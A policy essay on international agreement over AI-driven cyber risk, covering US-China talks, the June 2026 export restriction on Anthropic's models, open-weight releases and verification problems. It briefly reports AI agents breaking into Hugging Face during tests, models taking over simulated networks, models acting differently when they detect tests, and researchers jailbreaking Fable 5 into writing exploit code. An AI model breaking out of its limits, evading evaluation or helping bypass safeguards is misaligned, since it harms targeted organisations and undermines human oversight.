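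Being able to measure a risk doesn't mean that rivals can measure it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out several difficulties:

- To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would share this with a rival.
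- The techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model could also help a rival improve its own models.
- A good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress.

Some researchers think rivals could more easily cooperate on shared procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents, and ways to check each other's claims. The record so far fits this view, since the governments that have jointly tested models' hacking skills are mostly close allies, such as Britain and the United States. Clear tests therefore do more to help rival countries reach the same conclusion separately than to help them work together.

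### The same software and the same tools

A flaw in a popular browser or operating system exposes people in almost every country. The WannaCry ransomware reached at least 100 countries in a day. Governments therefore share an interest in fixing widely used software, but their intelligence agencies also have an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed.

Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* describes US intelligence agencies' interest in both defensive and offensive uses of AI after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A person familiar with several agencies' thinking told the publication that they "want secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well". The agencies are known to stockpile exploits for future use. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected a difficult discussion about this, because a flaw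 that Americans exploit in an enemy's network may also exist in US infrastructure.

An agency that finds a software flaw can report it, which also gives its rivals the patch, or keep it secret, which leaves its own country's hospitals exposed. AI might make reporting more attractive, since a secret flaw is less useful if a rival's model can find it next month. This is speculation, and no agency has said that it now reports more flaws for this reason.

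Governments' shared interest in defensive tools also has a mixed effect on agreement. Because every government has a use for a model that finds software flaws, none needs persuading that such models matter, but few would agree to go without one. In Hass and Chan's interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, the China specialist Kyle Chan thinks neither country is likely to accept binding limits on military AI that might put it at a disadvantage.

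### Agencies that already exist

When the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned about AI in June 2026, their agencies already advised companies, exchanged information and responded to attacks, so no new organisation was needed. Researchers also had established ways to report a flaw to the people who could fix it.

Diplomats have some experience too. David Edelman, who worked for years in a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity, describes it as a place where experts could look for common understandings that governments were then free to adopt or ignore. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests three measures that would build on this kind of work: a list of protected types of infrastructure, voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and emergency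 contacts in each government. The infrastructure list resembles the UN's 2015 norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

But the same institutions can spread distrust. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The US government has restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds.

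Existing institutions also don't explain why governments and researchers agree more readily on cyber risk than on biological risk. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975, long before any comparable agreement on cyberattacks. Institutions do more to explain why there is more agreement on both of these risks than on loss of control.

### A common enemy

Officials and experts most often attribute this agreement to the threat that criminals and terrorists pose to rival states alike. Edelman says the American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks meet in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Chan argues that both countries are potential targets and that cooperation against such attackers "does not require broad trust". Xiao calls misuse by these groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned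 talks as a way to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker uses whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. No government can prevent that alone. Bucknall and colleagues see this as a common reason for rivals to cooperate, and give the example of American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

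The common enemy explains why governments talk about misuse before loss of control. It doesn't explain why they put cyber before biology, because Edelman, Chan and Xiao all mention biological misuse too. Edelman suggests that bioterrorism may be too sensitive for Trump and Xi to discuss.

It also leaves out attacks by governments. If Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 is correct, one of the two countries in these talks was behind the best-known AI-driven spying campaign. Two governments can easily agree that gangs shouldn't have hacking tools and still use such tools themselves.

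This may be why there has been more discussion than agreement. In early September, Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the US wanted to talk to China about jointly monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. An anonymous source also described a proposal to ask both countries' AI companies to "police themselves" and share information. A White House official denied that any such talks were planned. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), US officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

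### Cyber, biology and loss of control compared

| | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past harm | Frequent and costly, including some attacks in which AI did much of the work | Rare attacks, with AI's contribution still mostly a forecast | Break-ins by AI agents during tests, with little direct damage |
| Safe testing | Fairly easy on simulated networks | Possible only for parts of the process | Hard, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test |
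| Who would be hurt | Mainly the organisations attacked and the people who rely on them | Potentially anyone, if the disease spreads | Disputed, but potentially everyone |
| Institutions | Security agencies, reporting channels, a cybercrime treaty and UN norms | A treaty banning the weapons, and public health agencies | A few testing institutes and companies' own rules |
| Worst case | Long failures of power, water, hospitals or banks, with many deaths | A pandemic that kills millions | People permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems |

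A major reason for the agreement is that researchers can test cyber risk more directly than biological risk. They can let a model attack a copy of a company's network, then delete the copy. They can't let anyone make and release a pathogen to find out how much a model helped, so they ask the model questions or study harmless parts of the work and estimate the rest. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reflects this difference in its summary of the evidence, which says that people are already using AI to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, while the detailed biological and chemical information that models provide "could potentially lower barriers" to misuse.

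Loss of control is even harder to test, because a test has to show what a model would do if it had a real opportunity. GCSP calls this risk the "most debated and difficult to define" of its four. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists cyberattacks and new bioweapons among the more immediate threats, and mentions a powerful AI system with its own aims when "looking further ahead".

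However, governments do address loss of control. In a July 2026 speech that Xiao quotes, Xi called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Governments can endorse that phrase while meaning different things by it. One might want a person to approve every use of a weapon, while another might want proof that developers can shut down a model that resists. Since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, governments have had concrete cases to discuss, which they lacked in 2024.

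The AI risks with the strongest evidence tend to have the least severe worst cases. Ireland's health service recovered all its servers about four months after a cyberattack, but deaths in a pandemic cannot be reversed. That may be why Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, although OpenAI plans for cyber disasters too.

Governments might still agree on cyber risk first because they can check estimates of its damage against actual losses. Suppose, for illustration, that cyberattacks cost a country $10 billion every year, and another danger has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected yearly loss from the second danger is $20 billion, twice as much, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If experts' estimates of that probability range from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the expected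 loss is anywhere from $200 billion to $200 million. Officials will find it much easier to agree on the $10 billion, even if the other danger is worse.

### People with different worries meet here

AI models' cyber abilities matter to people with very different worries. Police care about ransomware, and intelligence services about spying. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, worries most that models will let small groups shut down power plants and water systems. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* explains that owners often can't update these systems for fear of causing other failures.

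Others worry about the theft of the models themselves. A model that is good at breaking into networks could help steal another model, and a thief with a closed model's weights would escape most of its developer's safeguards. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Defense One that the government should help Anthropic prevent "Chinese model theft". But McGlynn and colleagues found concern about stolen weights in both US and Chinese documents.

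People worried about loss of control see hacking as one of the main ways an AI system could get past its limits. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by much the same steps an ordinary intruder would take. The Center for American Progress, another US think tank, warns that losing control of AI could lead to cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure.

Xiao adds a danger that concerns diplomats and generals. If a faulty AI system in one country broke into a network in another, the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone worked out what had happened.

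One test result can therefore matter to all these people. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in Zero Energy, the result gave them some evidence about each of their concerns, whether criminals with a good tool, spies, or agents that attack without being told to. They can agree that the ability is important without agreeing on which of these threats is most likely.

Governments and researchers agree mainly about AI systems' cyber abilities, and much less about what to do. Safeguards on public models, for example, hinder criminals but not agents that a developer is running internally. Siskind wants the United States to keep its lead over China, while Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks.

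### Has the danger been exaggerated?

Some critics think cyber risk is prominent partly because AI companies benefit from frightening people. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some developers' announcements as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a term for marketing that works by making people anxious. They argue that developers have enormous costs, depend on investors' confidence and can easily lose their lead to a competitor, so each needs to appear to have the most powerful model. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, the month after it announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. Investors may have had many other reasons to invest, but the company had a lot to gain from appearing to be far ahead of its competitors.

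Commentators can then make the claims more dramatic. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations called Mythos Preview's hacking ability potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history. At the time, Anthropic and its partners were using the model to find and fix flaws.

The best reply is that government testers, who have no AI models to sell, also found large gains. Woodward and Rogoyski report some of these results themselves, including the NCSC's nearly sixfold increase. British and American testers also found that Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese company that neither government had any reason to promote, could sometimes take over a simulated network. AISI's later results on Zero Energy were stronger than most of the early announcements. Companies may have exaggerated the consequences, but the models' abilities did improve. Testers have much less evidence about how much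 harm this causes.

Companies' interests don't explain why cyber risk in particular is prominent. A developer could attract just as much attention by warning about bioweapons or runaway AI, and several have. The main difference is that fear of cyberattacks also helps to sell AI for cyber defence.

Ease of measurement and the interests of security agencies are more convincing sources of bias. Testers produce results on hacking because they know how to test it. Those results reach agencies whose job is to prevent cyberattacks, and the agencies issue warnings. No comparable agency is responsible for warning about mass manipulation or people's growing dependence on AI companions. This is an inference from how the institutions work, but these biases would make cyber risk prominent even if other risks were equally serious.

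Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion article, makes the related argument that countries frame AI risk in ways that suit their own interests. When the United States talks about "existential risks" from the most advanced models, American companies become both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it has experience as a regulator. China presents AI safety as a global public good that a few countries shouldn't monopolise. This argument is probably partly true, but it fits cyber risk less well than existential risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai rejects risk assessments that the US defines alone, but still puts cyberattacks first in a list of subjects for cooperation.

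### What might get less attention

Cai also warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. A government that sees every capable model as a possible weapon may restrict research or trade that has little to do with cyberattacks.

Others want more attention to everyday harms. Woodward and Rogoyski think public records of AI incidents should include failures such as wrong medical diagnoses and market manipulation, as well as security breaches. According to CADE's summary, the International AI Safety Report covers fraud, fake intimate images, lost entry-level jobs and people who trust AI's answers too much. Many people who never suffer an AI-driven cyberattack will experience these problems.

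Cyber risk may be prominent in international discussions because governments need each other's help with it. A country can pass its own laws on children's use of chatbots, but it can't patch another country's computers or arrest criminals who live there. This is a more likely reason than ease of agreement, since Xiao suspects that protecting children and helping workers adapt may be the easiest subjects for China and the United States because they are the least politically sensitive.

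It isn't clear that the focus on cyber risk takes attention away from these other problems. None of these critics measures the effect, and the UN secretary-general's recent speech to the Security Council on AI barely mentioned cyberspace. The risk is more concrete when governments decide which models to examine. If the American early-access scheme selects models mainly by their hacking ability, officials may not get early access to a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in another way.

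## What keeps governments from agreeing on common rules?

The governments that warn about AI-driven attacks also break into other countries' networks, and their agencies want AI models that help them do it. A strict rule against AI-driven break-ins would bind them as well as criminals. Governments also disagree about who should control access to the best models. That dispute intensified in June 2026, when the United States cut off its allies' access to two of these models overnight.

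### States want these tools too

Some states are fairly open about attacking networks. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the US Defense Department promised to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile hackers at the source before they reach American networks. Britain announced a National Cyber Force in 2020 for offensive operations. After Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, Morgan Adamski, formerly of US Cyber Command, told Defense One there was "obviously a huge potential" in it for the government's offensive teams. Agencies say much less about whether they already use such models in attacks, so most of the evidence comes from former officials, anonymous sources and companies that catch foreign spies.

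Countries under attack want offensive tools as well. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked for volunteers to join an "IT Army". Saito and colleagues report that about 300,000 people subscribed to the IT Army's channel within weeks, and that the group also has an in-house team with likely links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence. The group has targeted Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services, among others. A government fighting for survival is unlikely to give up AI agents that could do this work better.

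Two rival states might both be safer if neither used AI agents against the other. But each gains by keeping its agents whatever the other does, and neither can easily check whether the other has given them up. This helps explain why governments condemn criminals more readily than they limit themselves. The UN's voluntary norms put some targets, such as critical infrastructure, off limits but don't forbid ordinary spying. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

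### The June 2026 export restriction

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

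US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A senior official blamed the resulting export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concern (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision to impose the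 controls rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the bypass was dangerous. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave foreign spies nothing new. But this doesn't fully address the government's fear, because a better jailbreak might have exposed the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects someone to find a broad jailbreak eventually.

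The government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders can't tell how strong its case was. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Earlier in the year, the administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

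On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days the only version in use was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. This is understandable, since a government can vet a list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of users.

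Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Many foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

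In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Is using a model an export?

The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never applied export controls to the use of a running model. The order relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds problems with both.

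The first problem is that foreign users never receive the model. They send it text over the internet and get text back. The export control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

Under the bureau's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is actually revealed to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat reveals the model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The government might reply that a rival could train its own model if it collected enough of the answers. But the rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control, even though engineers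 can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program.

The order's scope is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide these questions.

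The legal authority was doubtful, but it was still enough to take both models offline the same day. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary scheme for early government access. That threat means the scheme is not entirely voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

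### How allies reacted

The United States refused the United Kingdom's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The UK's own AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Both models were still switched off when the Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning about AI-driven attacks on 22 June, so the United States was denying its closest allies two of the best tools for dealing with the attacks it was warning them about.

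France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europeans would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). Politicians who agree on little else, from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders, called for Europe to control more of its own AI (AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026)).

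The order also undercut the Trump administration's 2025 plan to get allies to build on American AI. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, notes that the EU was preparing to join a US-led alliance on AI supply chains when it lost access along with everyone else. The European Commission accepted that powerful models may need restrictions but objected to treating trusted partners like adversaries.

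### Countries without a leading AI developer

Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, estimates that the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost would be 8 to 43 times as high after three years, and few governments could continue to afford it.

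A country without leading AI models of its own may face attackers who use the best models while its defenders can't. Spies working for the United States or China can use those countries' models, and criminals can download open-weight ones. The country's hospitals and power companies may depend on a foreign AI service that another government can cut off.

This danger still lies mostly in the future. The June restriction lasted less than three weeks, and defenders could still use slightly older models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, which an organisation can fix without a leading model. But losing access during a wave of attacks would be much worse, and a government could threaten to cut off access in an unrelated dispute.

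### What these countries could do

One proposal is to guarantee foreign partners access to the most advanced models. At the G7 summit in June, Macron discussed letting "trusted partners" use them, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). This would be the quickest remedy, because the models already exist. But a government can break its guarantee in an emergency, when the partner needs it. Lutnick's list of approved users could change at any time, and even Britain, a US ally, had not received an exemption. Poorer countries might never get onto such a list. Adding partners would also create more places where someone could steal or misuse access.

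Countries could instead pool their money and computers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show that middle powers are stronger together. But European governments disagree about how much to spend, and a shared data centre would probably still need American chips. In November 2026 the United States added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers would pass them on (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Pooling could therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. It might still be worthwhile for running models, which costs far less than training the best ones.

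Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer's permission. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lawfare interprets these releases as responses to the order, but the order could have affected only their timing and marketing, because training such models takes longer than a day.

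These models are months behind the best closed ones, and a country that relies on them also relies on China continuing to publish new ones. If China stopped, existing copies would keep working but would soon fall behind what attackers could use. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining all three remedies with ordinary security work, which no foreign government can take away.

### The dispute over open weights

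Nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release, and people often cite this fact both to argue for restricting such models and to argue for encouraging them. People worried about misuse see every release as a permanent risk, while CEPA, a US think tank, considers this permanence an attraction because "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use".

One country's decision about whether companies may publish AI models also affects all the others. If China allows a company to publish a model, Britain can't keep British criminals from downloading it. Attackers can still use Chinese models if the United States bans American companies from publishing theirs. A national restriction therefore achieves little unless the other countries with major developers have similar rules.

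China's official position favours openness. In a keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This fits China's commercial interests, since free models attract customers who distrust American suppliers. But Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could restrict future models if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

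Americans are divided too. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, from AEI, another US think tank, argues for more openness but also raises the concern that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at cybersecurity. AISI found no open-weight model that good in its July tests, but by December it had found one that matched Mythos 5.

How much the release of an open model helps or harms a country depends on what its defenders already have. American companies with access to the best closed models gain little from an open one, while attackers who can't get past the closed models' safeguards may gain a lot. In a country that might lose access to closed models, defenders gain much more. Two governments could therefore choose opposite policies even if they accepted the same test results.

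However, access to a model helps defenders only if they can act on what it finds, and a hospital without security staff often can't. The case for openness is therefore strongest for countries that have skilled defenders but no leading AI company, such as France or Japan, and weaker for those that lack both.

### Why promises are hard to check

Inspectors can't count copies of an AI model the way they can count missiles. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A government could promise to delete a model, let inspectors watch the deletion, and still keep a hidden copy.

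Chips are easier to track, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre. The November rule also requires licences for chips in data centres, even those in other countries, that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies. The US government's Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as closing a loophole in its limits on shipments. But tracking chips reveals very little about attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, which buys too little computing for an inspector to notice. Joint tracking would also need China's cooperation, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* lists American chip restrictions among the Chinese side's main concerns in unofficial talks.

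Even a full list of a country's models wouldn't show whether it uses them for defence or attack. Safeguards can partly separate these uses, but a government that runs its own copy of a model can switch them off, as official testers already do.

Governments could agree to limit behaviour instead, for example by promising not to attack hospitals, but they would then need to find out who broke the promise. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only because OpenAI announced it, and a hostile government would have kept quiet. Anthropic could link GTG-1002 to China partly because it had records of the group's accounts. It would not have had those records if the group had run an open-weight model.

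With an autonomous agent, investigators also have to find out what its operator told it to do. If an agent run from one country shut down a hospital in another, the first government could blame a volunteer or claim that the agent had exceeded its instructions, and either could be true. Saito and colleagues argue that the laws of war depend on how many of the harmful decisions a person made before launching the system, and that existing tools for governing AI don't record this.

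### What happened with encryption

The US government has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition and restricted its export. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the policy failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

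Open-weight models are hard to control because copying them costs almost nothing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will find a way around any single point of control over AI.

Closed models are easier to control than encryption programs were. The government couldn't recall an encryption program because it ran on the user's own computer, whereas Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and it disappeared worldwide within hours. A skilled programmer could also write an encryption program from a published description, while training a leading model takes far more money and computing power than most countries have.

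The consequences of failure may differ as well. Encryption made spying and police work harder, but it mainly protected the people who used it. The world coped well with the spread of encryption, but that is weak evidence that it would cope with the spread of AI models, because a model can also break into someone else's computer.

Satellite navigation, Woodward and Rogoyski's other example, is a better comparison for closed models. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many of the European countries were American allies. Doing the same with AI would be harder, because a navigation satellite can work for a decade or more, but a country that trained its own leading model would have to replace it within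 about a year to keep up.
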